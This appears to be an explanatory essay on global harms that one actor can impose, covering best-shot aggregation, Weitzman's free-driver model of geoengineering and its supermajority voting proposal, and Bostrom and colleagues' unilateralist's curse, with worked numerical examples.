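# When one actor can impose a harm on everyone: best-shot global bads, the free-driver problem and the unilateralist's curse

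## Outcomes that one actor can impose on everyone

A best-shot global bad harms everyone, and its level equals the largest single contribution to it, so one actor is enough to cause it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a hypothetical case in which each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can lower the earth's average temperature by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately whether to do it. Nineteen decline, but one concludes that the benefits of a cooler planet would outweigh the drawbacks. It releases the aerosols, and the global average temperature falls by almost 1 degree.

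If one of twenty actors goes ahead, the other nineteen cannot prevent the outcome by refusing. The same is true when one member of a research group describes a dangerous discovery at a conference against colleagues' wishes, or when a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters, which no one can then recall. Economists and philosophers have argued that such acts will happen too often, either because actors' interests conflict or because some actors make honest mistakes. Both arguments use the same rule for how separate actions combine into a common result.

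### Public goods, public bads and externalities

An externality is an effect of one party's conduct on others for which no one pays. Some externalities reach everybody. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) defines a pure public good as one that nobody can keep others from consuming, and that remains equally available to others when one person consumes it. National defence and weather forecasts are standard examples. Nobody can avoid a pure public bad, such as pollution, and one person's exposure to it does not reduce anyone else's.

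Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, explains why public goods tend to be undersupplied in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If people who contribute nothing receive as much of the good as people who contribute, each would rather leave it to others, which economists call free-riding. Within a country, the state can counter this with taxes, conscription and fines. No world government can compel states in the same way, so the supply of a global public good depends on what states choose to contribute. With a best-shot bad, the concern is too much supply rather than too little, because one willing actor is enough to produce it for everyone.

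### How separate contributions combine

Suppose that each of n actors contributes an amount qᵢ, and let Q be the amount that everyone then lives with. Economists distinguish three main rules that lead from the separate contributions to the total:

- Sum: Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ
- Weakest link: Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)
- Best shot: Q = max(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

The sum is the textbook case, and greenhouse gases fit it because a tonne has the same effect whichever country emits it. The names of the other two come from a 1983 paper in *Public Choice* by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), his short correction to that paper, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount of the good available to the community and xᵢ is individual i's contribution. Kovenock and Roberson, who study attacks on networks of targets, trace the weakest-link name to his example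 of a circular island where each resident builds a stretch of dike along the shore. The lowest stretch determines how well the island can withstand a flood.

In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett gives real examples of the weakest-link and best-shot rules. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, since polio threatens everybody as long as it survives in a single country. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine follows the best-shot rule. A private American foundation paid for the research on both polio vaccines to help American patients, and the rest of the world then used them.

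### The same harm seen from the side of prevention

Now let the qᵢ be contributions to a harm that combine by the best-shot rule, and let M be the most that any actor could contribute. Actor i's restraint is the amount it forgoes, rᵢ = M − qᵢ. The harm that everyone escapes is R = M − Q. It follows that

R = M − max(q₁, …, qₙ) = min(M − q₁, …, M − qₙ) = min(r₁, …, rₙ).

Protection from the harm therefore equals the restraint of the least restrained actor, so a best-shot bad can also be described as a case of weakest-link restraint.

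In this example, three actors, A, B and C, can each contribute up to 10 units. A contributes nothing, B contributes 2 and C contributes 7, so their restraints are 10, 8 and 3. The table compares the harm under the sum and best-shot rules, first for these contributions and then after some changes.

| Contributions of A, B, C | Harm if contributions add up | Harm under best shot | Smallest restraint |
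|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 7 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If B gives up its 2 units, the harm falls under the sum rule but stays at 7 under the best-shot rule. If C cuts 6 of its 7 units, the best-shot harm falls by only 5, because B's 2 units are now the largest contribution. The harm disappears only when all three contribute nothing.

Many acts, such as making a discovery public, have no intermediate levels. Each qᵢ is then 0 or 1, and Q becomes 1 as soon as any actor chooses 1, so avoiding the harm requires every capable actor to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse, the spoiler case, in which any one member can block an initiative that needs everyone. In the Norse myth they retell, the god Baldr may leave the underworld if all things weep for him, but one giantess refuses.

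The equivalence covers quantities but not incentives. Weakest-link goods are comparatively easy to supply when everyone wants them, as Barrett's account of smallpox in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume shows. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one has a strong reason to do the same, because this completes the eradication and frees it from the cost of future vaccination. In the cooling case, the restraint of nineteen states gives the twentieth no comparable reason to hold back, because it wants a cooler planet or believes that the world needs one.

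### Goods, bads and "mutual restraint"

Most work on the best-shot rule concerns goods, which the rule tends to undersupply. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. Under the best-shot rule one contribution is enough, so everyone can hope that someone else will make it. If the good is replaced with a harm that some actor is keen to bring about, the same rule produces an excess.

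Writers have no settled vocabulary for harms that one actor can impose on everyone. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett calls antibiotic resistance a global public bad and lists it among the weakest-link problems, because if just one country fails to guard against resistance, resistant strains can develop there and spread abroad. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which the attackers follow the best-shot rule and the defenders the weakest-link rule, so both names apply to the same event. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter each on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, and another titled "Mutual restraint: agreeing what states ought not to do". An agreement among the twenty states to leave the sunlight alone would belong under that heading. However, "mutual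 restraint" covers more than best-shot bads. Barrett had earlier used the phrase for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where the damage depends on total emissions and a lapse by one small country does little.

The word "bad" raises a more serious difficulty. In *Book Review*, an assessment of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett treats international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly argues that it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion on either practice, and that the public-goods framework is appealing because it deals with outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. The objection applies well beyond cloning. Anyone who calls a cooler planet a public bad is siding with the nineteen states, since a country losing its harvests to heat could see the same cooling as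 a benefit.

Weitzman addresses this difficulty by coining the word "gob" for a commodity that may be good or bad depending on who consumes it and how much. The best-shot rule applies to a gob exactly as it applies to a harm. But a smaller amount of a gob is no longer better for everyone, so the claim that one actor's choice produces too much needs an argument. That argument depends on why the actor acts.

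### Interests, judgements and malice

One reason an actor might impose an outcome on everyone is that its interests differ from theirs. Weitzman imagines a future in which rising seas threaten Bangladesh, or high temperatures and an altered monsoon damage Indian agriculture, while much of the rest of the world fears any attempt to dim the sun. A government that goes ahead under such pressure may be entirely right about the consequences, but it wants a different temperature from the others. If the intervention is cheap, the actor who wants the most of it sets the level for everybody. Weitzman calls this actor the free driver, in contrast to the free rider, who leaves the work to others.

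Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor wants what is best for all and goes ahead only if the initiative seems to serve the common good. Some actors overestimate its value and others underestimate it, and the actor with the most favourable estimate decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting surplus of initiatives the unilateralist's curse.

The remedy depends on whether the actor is pursuing its own interest or has misjudged the common good. A government that had misjudged the common good would stop if it learned exactly what its act would do to everyone, but one pursuing its own interest would still go ahead. Sharing data and reasoning can therefore prevent an honest mistake, but it cannot settle a conflict over how warm the planet should be. That requires some way of weighing one country's preference against another's.

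Actual motives are often mixed. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits at the time, and many people were in a position to introduce them. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and looked forward to "a spot of hunting". The first remark was a badly wrong estimate of the effect on everybody, while the second described a private benefit. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland, but we can't tell from this account whether a better forecast would have stopped him.

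Some actors impose harm deliberately. Kovenock and Roberson quote the Irish Republican Army's statement after it failed to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher in 1984: "We only have to be lucky once". For a government that must protect every possible target, the targets form a weakest-link network. Barrett observes in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume that defence against bioterrorism has the same structure. He expects countries to underspend on prevention, because each receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and cannot rely on the others to stop an attack. He expects them to put more into limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. An attacker who wants harm for its own sake is not making an honest mistake that others could correct, and will not accept a vote on how much harm there should be, so protection consists largely of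 denying such attackers the means to cause it.

### What makes a case a pure one

The two arguments apply most directly when one actor can produce the outcome alone, the act takes few resources, others cannot undo it, and it has the same effect whoever carries it out.

If any increase needed the support of two actors, the largest contribution would no longer determine the outcome. With preferred levels of 0, 2 and 7, the outcome would be 2, because nobody else would support the actor who wants 7 in going higher. Whether cooling the planet meets the first condition depends on how other states respond. Weitzman writes that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it "if unopposed". The Salata Institute's *New paper* (2025), a Harvard notice of work by Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith, names the United States and China as the only countries able to do it at scale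 over the objections of other nations. The two claims are compatible because Weitzman's covers only the case where other states stand aside, and a country that needs them to do so cannot yet impose cooling on them.

A high cost brings back free-riding, because an actor that wants the outcome may wait for somebody else to pay for it, or settle for less than it would like. Weitzman cites a rough estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost eight billion dollars a year. That is small compared with the cost of cutting emissions, and he treats it as zero in his model.

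Weitzman points out that if every actor could freely reverse what another had done, the outcome would be undefined, because they would never settle on a level. He assumes that others cannot freely reverse cooling, because counter-geoengineering, or deliberately warming the planet again, is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues think that the unilateralist's curse persists in a milder form when others can undo the act, because people waste resources correcting mistakes and may waste more by repeatedly undoing each other's actions. An actor can sometimes reverse its own act even when others cannot. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two, and the temperature then returned to its baseline. A state that cools the planet could likewise let it warm again by stopping, even if nobody else could make it stop. But a scientist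 who publishes a dangerous finding and later regrets it cannot take it back.

Bostrom and colleagues explicitly assume the fourth condition, that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. This makes the actors interchangeable, so only the most favourable estimate among them counts. The assumption fails when skill or intention changes the result. A government with good monitoring might disperse particles more safely than one without it. If it believed this, it would have a further motive to act first, because it would expect someone less careful to do so otherwise.

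## The free-driver argument: whoever wants most decides for all

Cutting greenhouse-gas emissions is expensive and invites free-riding. In *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1996) argued that deliberate intervention in the climate could avoid much of this difficulty. Putting reflective material in the stratosphere or in orbit would not depend on how whole populations behave, on national regulations or on every country taking part. States would only have to agree on what to do, how much to do and who should pay. Schelling thought this might "immensely simplify greenhouse policy", because states already have experience of sharing costs.

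Weitzman credits Schelling with first seeing that low cost reverses the climate problem. Schelling also saw that countries might clash over such a programme. In *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, Millard-Ball (2012) quotes a passage from Schelling's article in which a Philippine coast guard cutter sets out to suppress a hurricane and meets a Chinese naval vessel with heavier guns.

### When one country's benefit covers the whole cost

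Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, considers the low cost of geoengineering a danger as well as an attraction. He says that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would require cutting worldwide emissions by 60–80%. A single country could use geoengineering, by which he means reflecting sunlight, to offset the warming from its own emissions and everybody else's.

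Barrett expects someone to go ahead with the project if its benefit to the country that gains most exceeds its total cost, because that country would gain by acting alone if all the others held back. Any other country whose benefit exceeds the cost would also be willing, so the theory doesn't predict which of them will pay. If no single country's benefit covers the cost, a group of countries can still gain by sharing it, provided their combined benefits exceed it. There are then two possible equilibria, one in which the group goes ahead and one in which nobody does.

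Whether a country would gain by acting alone depends on C, as the figures Barrett cites show. One estimate puts the damage from climate change to the United States at the equivalent of about 2.5 billion dollars a year. He reports two estimates of the annual cost, 1 billion dollars and 8 billion. Counting climate damage alone, the United States would gain by acting by itself at the lower cost, but would need partners at the higher one.

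The climatologist Michael MacCracken doubted that a coalition could keep paying for such a programme. Barrett replies that the climate would respond quickly if the programme stopped, so any country with a reason to join at the start would have at least as strong a reason to continue. Barrett also doubts that countries could keep a promise never to try geoengineering. Some scientists favoured such a promise because it would leave emission cuts as the only option.

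Barrett concludes that the main problem is who should decide, and compares two precedents. CERN's twenty European member states and their partners went ahead with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, without consulting the rest of the world. A safety review had found no basis for any conceivable threat, but nobody could calculate the chance of a catastrophe with certainty. By contrast, in 1998 the World Health Organization asked all 190 of its members whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus, held in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia wanted to keep its stock, four countries including the United States were undecided, and the 74 others that replied favoured destruction. The United States then said it wanted to keep its stock too, and the members agreed by acclamation to let both countries hold the virus for research for three more years, and later extended the period.

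Barrett considers geoengineering closer to the collider case, since no institution tells countries what they may do. He proposes an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, followed by a revised climate convention and a protocol on when states may use geoengineering. Wider consultation also has limits. In the smallpox case, most countries that replied wanted the virus destroyed, but the two that held it kept it.

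The condition B₁ > C indicates only whether someone will cool the planet. Weitzman's model addresses how much cooling there will be and whether that is more than the world as a whole should want.

### Too much and too little

Weitzman circulated the first version of his model in 2012. It has n nations, and the citizens of nation i all prefer the same level of cooling, xᵢ, which best offsets the climate damage they suffer. Cooling is therefore a "gob", meaning that more of it is good for nation i up to xᵢ and bad beyond that.

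Let y be the level of cooling that everyone actually gets. A citizen who prefers level x then suffers one of two losses:

- Type I loss, if y is above x: λ(y − x)
- Type II loss, if y is below x: (1 − λ)(x − y)

The names come from statistics, where a type I error is a false alarm and a type II error is a failure to detect something real. Weitzman illustrates them with a criminal trial, in which convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. He assumes that λ is greater than 1/2 because too much geoengineering may be more dangerous than too little, though he accepts that the reverse could be true in some scenarios. If λ is 3/4, a degree too much does three times the harm of a degree too little. The losses measure how far the outcome is from what each nation wants, so an "error" in the model doesn't mean that anyone is mistaken.

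If the level is below what the keenest nation wants, that nation adds more particles at no cost to itself. The others can withhold their own particles but cannot remove anybody else's, so those who want less end up contributing nothing. The outcome is therefore

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Particles from different countries add up in the air, just as their emissions do. The outcome is best-shot because adding particles costs nothing and nobody can remove them. The free driver gets the amount it wants, and every nation that wanted less suffers a type I loss.

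### Why the best level is also the result of a vote

Weitzman defines the socially optimal level as the one that minimises the sum of all citizens' losses. Let F(y) be the share of the world's people who want y or less. If the level rises slightly above y, each of these people loses λ per unit of extra cooling, while everyone else gains 1 − λ. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) + λ − 1.

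If this is negative, the increase does more good than harm. It is negative exactly when 1 − F(y), the share of people who want more cooling, is greater than λ. The level should therefore keep rising until the share who want more is no larger than λ.

Suppose people vote on the level. An increase needs a share λ of the voters, and a decrease needs a share 1 − λ. Weitzman's theorem is that a level is socially optimal if and only if it is an equilibrium of this vote, meaning that it defeats or ties with every alternative.

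To prove this, Weitzman starts from the optimal level, y*, and considers a proposal for any higher level. Everyone who wants y* or less would rather stay at y*. Only people who want more than y* could support the proposal, and their share is at most λ, so it cannot defeat y*. A proposed cut fails similarly, because the share of people who want less than y* is at most 1 − λ.

For the other direction of the proof, if y* is an equilibrium of the vote, neither a tiny increase nor a tiny decrease can defeat it. So at most a share λ of people want more, and at most a share 1 − λ want less. Together these are exactly the conditions for the lowest total loss. When λ is 1/2, the result is the median-voter theorem, in which the level preferred by the middle voter wins under simple majority rule.

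### An example with five nations

Suppose five nations with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling, and λ is 3/4. The table gives the average loss at each level and the shares of people who would want more or less cooling.

| Degrees of cooling | Average loss | Share wanting more | Share wanting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 40% | 40% |
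| 1 | 0.395 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0% | 80% |

Without any rules, the nation that wants 2 degrees of cooling imposes it on everyone. The overshoots for the five nations are 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1 and 0 degrees, which add up to 6.3. Multiplying by 3/4 and dividing by five gives an average loss of 0.945, about five times the loss from no cooling at all. Even the nation that wants 1 degree would prefer no cooling to 2 degrees, because a degree too much harms it more than a degree too little.

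The lowest average loss, 0.175, comes at 0.2 degrees. From there, an increase to 0.5 fails because only 60% of voters support it and it needs 75%. A cut to 0 also fails, because it has 20% support and needs 25%. From any other starting point, a proposal to move to 0.2 would pass. For example, 80% would support moving up from 0, and 80% would support moving down from 2.

The free driver's level is not always excessive. If four of the five nations wanted 2 degrees of cooling and the fifth wanted none, the average loss would be 0.3 with 2 degrees and 0.4 with none. The supermajority vote would also choose 2 degrees, because 80% of people want it. Whether the free driver cools too much therefore depends on how many others want the same amount. Weitzman notes that society might be better off with the free driver's choice than with no geoengineering.

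### The three-quarters proposal

Weitzman proposes a permanent international body with an assembly that gives each country votes in proportion to its population. Raising the level of geoengineering would require three quarters of the votes, while one quarter would be enough to lower it. An executive would carry out the assembly's decisions and penalise violations, and a judicial branch would settle disputes.

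He admits that he chose three quarters "somewhat arbitrarily", to give overdoing geoengineering three times the weight of underdoing it. He suggests that a more cautious person might prefer four fifths and a less cautious one two thirds. In the five-nation example, 0.2 degrees is still optimal with two thirds, while with four fifths every level from 0 to 0.2 is equally good. Ideally, Weitzman would have countries agree on λ at a constitutional convention, well before anyone was ready to act and while they were still unsure which side they would be on. The assembly could then respond to changes in what countries want without renegotiating the rule. He also points out that no group of voters can gain by misrepresenting its preferences under this kind of rule.

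Weitzman thinks the free-driver problem may be "ever-so-slightly easier" to resolve than free-riding. To reduce emissions, countries must agree on how to share an expensive effort before they can vote on the total. They can skip this first step with a free driver, because stopping someone from doing too much costs the others nothing. They then have to answer only one of Schelling's three questions, how much to do.

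However, Barrett asks whether countries that benefit from warming, or whose regional climate suffers from the cooling, should be compensated, and who would then assess the damage and make others pay. Weitzman leaves out compensation by assuming that countries neither make nor receive payments that change their behaviour.

### What the result depends on

The voting rule reaches the optimum only because a degree too much or too little is assumed to matter equally to everyone. Weitzman calls this "a very strong assumption" and says he has no strong foundation for it. Suppose the nation that wants 2 degrees faces the loss of its territory, so each missing degree hurts it ten times as much as it hurts the others. The vote still gives 0.2 degrees, because ballots don't record how much voters care. But the optimum is now 1 degree, and the supermajority rule does slightly worse than having no rule,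 with an average loss of 0.985 compared with 0.945 when the free driver decides.

The free driver's power also depends on other countries being unable to reverse the cooling it causes. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, drop this assumption and analyse whether the threat of warming the planet again could restrain the free driver. Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, report that the 2018 study found the threat does restrain the free driver, but may lead to an escalating contest between opposing interventions instead of cooperation.

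States must also obey the vote. In the original example, moving from 2 degrees to 0.2 reduces the other four nations' total loss by 4.3 but raises the free driver's loss by 0.45. The free driver is the only nation that loses by joining, and its participation matters most. The other four could afford to compensate it if they could turn their gains into money, but they would then have to negotiate who pays, which Weitzman hoped to avoid. They could instead threaten the free driver with penalties worse than a loss of 0.45.

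Weitzman concedes most of this. He writes that his proposal is "almost surely" naive, that there are very few precedents for binding international votes, and that he has no good answer to why a country would accept this limit on its sovereignty. Finus and Furini make the same criticism and add that he does not explain how to deal with countries that stay outside. Given its assumptions, his theorem identifies a good decision rule for states that have already agreed to be bound, but it gives the state that wants the most cooling no reason to agree.

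### Coalitions that keep others out

In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) doubt that a single small actor could sustain cooling that harmed much of the world, because the powers it harmed would intervene. They find it more plausible that a sufficiently powerful coalition could. They use climate-model results to estimate how different regions would fare, then treat the choice of a global temperature as a game between possible coalitions.

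Ricke and colleagues find that members have an incentive to keep the coalition as small as possible while still strong enough to act. Each new member has its own preferred climate and would move the common choice away from what the existing members want. Emissions agreements create different incentives, because each country that joins makes further cuts that benefit the existing members.

In the five-nation example, suppose that any three nations together are strong enough to cool the planet, and that a coalition chooses the level of cooling that minimises its members' total loss. The three nations that want 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees would choose 0.5. If they admitted the other two, the level would drop to 0.2, which all three original members like less. They would therefore prefer to keep the others out, even though 0.2 is better for the five nations as a whole.

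Ricke and colleagues assume that countries outside the coalition will not use geoengineering. Finus and Furini object that this "defines away the free-driving problem". Their objection is strong if several states could each go ahead despite opposition, but much weaker if only a powerful group could. In that case the free-driver argument is weaker too, because the country that wants the most cooling would have to find partners and compromise with them. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions* (Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, 2025) has since extended this research to more than 1,800 possible coalitions, using an economic model of climate policy and a simplified climate model.

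### The threat of cooling as a reason to cut emissions

Weitzman takes each country's preferred level of cooling as given. But a country wants less cooling if there is less warming to offset, so other countries can weaken its motive for cooling by cutting their emissions. Millard-Ball builds on this to argue that a credible threat of unilateral geoengineering could help solve free-riding on emissions.

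His title refers to Tuvalu, a low-lying island state that rising seas could make uninhabitable. If emissions continue, Tuvalu's best response may be to cool the planet, perhaps with a wealthy philanthropist's help, even if the side effects are severe. Other countries that fear those side effects may then find it worthwhile to cut emissions until Tuvalu no longer wants to act. The argument requires that geoengineering has harmful side effects and that the country using it can keep most of the benefits while other countries suffer much of the harm. Millard-Ball acknowledges that another country might instead destroy Tuvalu's equipment, but leaves this out of the model.

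In Millard-Ball's formal game, identical countries first decide whether to join a climate treaty, then choose their emission cuts, and finally make a yes-or-no choice about using geoengineering. If total cuts are below a certain level, every country would gain by deploying its own preferred scheme, and one country, chosen at random, succeeds. At or above that level, no country wants to deploy. If the damage from another country's scheme is large enough, the countries can sustain a treaty that all of them join and that cuts emissions just enough to prevent deployment.

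Finus and Furini use a version of the same model but reach a more restrictive conclusion. They show that the damage must be large enough to deter countries from leaving the treaty but small enough for the threat to remain credible. The following numbers illustrate both limits in a world of five countries:

- Each unit of emission cuts, wherever it takes place, is worth 1 to every country.
- A country that cuts q units pays q²/2.
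- If total cuts are Q, geoengineering is worth 30 − Q to the country that deploys it.
- Deployment costs each of the other four countries an amount d.

If geoengineering did not exist, only three countries would join a treaty, and total cuts would be 11 units. With geoengineering available, five countries in a treaty would need to cut 30 units in total, or 6 each, to prevent deployment. Each country would then receive 30 − 18 = 12.

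Now suppose one country leaves and the remaining four respond by cutting less. Total cuts drop to 13.6 units and someone deploys geoengineering. The country that left can expect to receive 16.56 − 0.8d. If the damage d is below 5.7, this is more than 12, so the country does better by leaving and the treaty collapses.

If d is above about 10.5, the threat fails for the opposite reason. The remaining four countries would find deployment so harmful that they would rather raise their own cuts to 7.3 units each to prevent it. The country that left foresees this and lets them make the extra cuts. The treaty therefore holds only if d is between 5.7 and about 10.5.

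The result also depends on whether treaty members can commit to their cuts before outsiders choose theirs, as Millard-Ball assumes. If they can, members can deliberately cut too little, so that a country that has quit must make up the shortfall or suffer the geoengineering. With the same numbers, this holds the treaty together if d is at least 16.9, because the country that left would have to cut at least 6 units and would gain nothing by leaving. Finus and Furini initially argued that the order of moves made no difference, but they withdrew this claim in 2025. Very high damage can therefore support or undermine a treaty, depending on whether its members can commit in advance.

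These models show that the prospect of a free driver doesn't necessarily weaken efforts to cut emissions. Millard-Ball claims only that a favourable outcome is as plausible as one in which geoengineering displaces emission cuts, and his model allows both. If the side effects are mild, countries use geoengineering and cut emissions less. Even if the side effects are severe, the cuts needed to prevent deployment may be too large for any one country to make, so every country expects geoengineering and none makes the extra cuts.

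The threat also has to come early enough. Weitzman has in mind a country that already faces severe climate damage and cannot wait. He cites calculations that about 70% of the peak rise in carbon dioxide would remain in the atmosphere a century after all emissions had stopped. By the time such a country was ready to act, emissions cuts by others could no longer remove its motive.

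## The unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

In Weitzman's model, the world gets too much cooling because one nation wants more of it than the others do. The unilateralist's curse arises from honest errors of judgement, so it can occur even when all the actors want the same outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how quickly the danger grows as more actors become able to start a harmful initiative. It is the published version of the 2013 draft, with the same model and more examples.

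"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while developing a vaccine. One of them reveals the discovery at a conference. Publishing it could help somebody build a weapon, but it could also help others prepare a defence, so scientists who all want to save lives can still disagree about whether to publish.

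### How a small chance of error becomes a large one

Let V* be the true value of an initiative for the common good, which is negative if the initiative would do harm. None of the N actors knows V*. Each forms an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

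Suppose V* is negative, so that everyone ought to hold back. An actor goes ahead by mistake if V* + d is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

An actor therefore declines with probability F(−V*). The world escapes the harm only if all N actors decline. Because their errors are independent, the probability of this is F(−V*) raised to the power N. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

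P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

The table gives P when the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of −1 is therefore a harm about as large as a typical error of judgement.

| Number of actors | Chance of going ahead, V* = −1 | Chance of going ahead, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
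| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

A lone actor correctly turns down an initiative worth −1 in 84.1% of cases. With twenty equally capable actors, the same initiative is almost certain to go ahead. Both the draft and the published article give a probability above 50% that it goes ahead with four actors, but the exact figure is 49.9%, so five actors are needed to pass 50%.

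Bostrom and colleagues use an example from journalism to illustrate the effect of the number of actors. Several news outlets may know the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged. If publishing the name could prejudice a trial, each editor has to weigh that risk against the public interest. The more outlets have the name, the more likely one of them is to print it.

Adding actors pushes the probability towards 100%, with one exception that Bostrom and colleagues prove in a note to the draft. If errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds that limit, nobody makes a big enough mistake to act. For instance, an initiative with a true value of −3 would never go ahead, however many actors there were, if none of them could overrate it by more than 2.

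Better evidence also reduces the danger. The probabilities depend on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors, so if the errors were half as large, an initiative worth −1 would have the lower probabilities in the right-hand column.

The curse can cause a greater expected loss for a moderately harmful initiative than for a very harmful one. With five actors, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead 84.2% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.42. The expected loss rises to 0.58 for an initiative worth −1, then falls to 0.22 at −2 and to 0.02 at −3, because very harmful initiatives are easy to recognise. This pattern depends on errors following a bell curve, in which large errors are extremely rare. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that disasters with a small probability and an enormous impact are different, because people have little data on them,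 have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. Such wide disagreement makes a large overestimate of an initiative's value more likely when the potential damage is greatest.

### What the model does not need

The actors in the model all aim at the common good. Bostrom and colleagues leave open what that consists of. It may depend on how well-being is distributed as well as on the total, and some initiatives may have value apart from anyone's well-being. But the actors must all be estimating the same thing. If one cares mainly about economic growth and another about wildlife, part of their disagreement is a conflict over goals, like the one in Weitzman's model.

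Harmful initiatives go ahead too often even if actors' estimates are correct on average and each actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. This happens because the two kinds of error have unequal effects. An actor that wrongly thinks a harmful initiative is good will go ahead with it, while one that thinks it even worse than it is will decline, as it would have with an accurate estimate.

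Pessimism can partly offset the curse, but it helps less as the number of actors grows. Suppose every actor's estimate is too low by 1 on average. A harmful initiative worth −1 then looks like −2 to a typical actor, and five actors start it 10.9% of the time instead of 57.8%. With twenty actors, it starts 36.9% of the time. Pessimism also makes a lone actor miss half of all initiatives worth +1, whereas a group of five, any of whom can go ahead, misses only about 3%. In such a group the curse does some good by offsetting the pessimism, although Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the two rarely balance.

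### The winner's curse

The argument adapts an older one about auctions. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies bid for the right to drill at sites in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers at Atlantic Richfield, one of the bidders, noticed that the sites it won usually held less oil than it had expected. Thaler and Imas (2025) explain in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the company won where its geologists had been particularly optimistic, so its wins were not a random sample of its bids.

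In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) considers an auction for an object that is worth the same to every bidder. Even if the bidders' estimates are correct on average, the highest bid will usually come from someone whose estimate is too high. The winner may lose money or make a smaller profit than expected.

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested this by holding 48 auctions in which business students at Boston University bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost an average of about $2.

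Bidders also did worse in larger groups. In laboratory auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin ran, groups of three to five bidders made 65.1% of the profit that a model of fully rational bidding predicted. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, when the model predicted a profit of $4.68. The subjects bid more aggressively as the competition grew, whereas a rational bidder would become more cautious, because beating six rivals is a stronger sign of having overestimated than beating two.

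Evidence from real auctions is less clear. Thaler cites one study that found companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases. A second study of the same sales, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies made profits. But it found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had consistently bid less.

Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning to initiatives that affect everyone. Just as the auctions a company wins are an unrepresentative sample of its bids, the harmful initiatives that go ahead are the ones that somebody has overrated. However, an overconfident bidder loses money on its own mistakes, and Thaler points out that construction firms that habitually fell for the winner's curse would soon go bankrupt. An actor who wrongly releases a dangerous finding may suffer no more than anybody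 else, so no similar mechanism removes the actors with the worst judgement.

### Why a group can judge well and still act badly

Large groups are often better judges than individuals, and the best-known explanation is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that people vote on a question with two possible answers, make their errors independently, and each have the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

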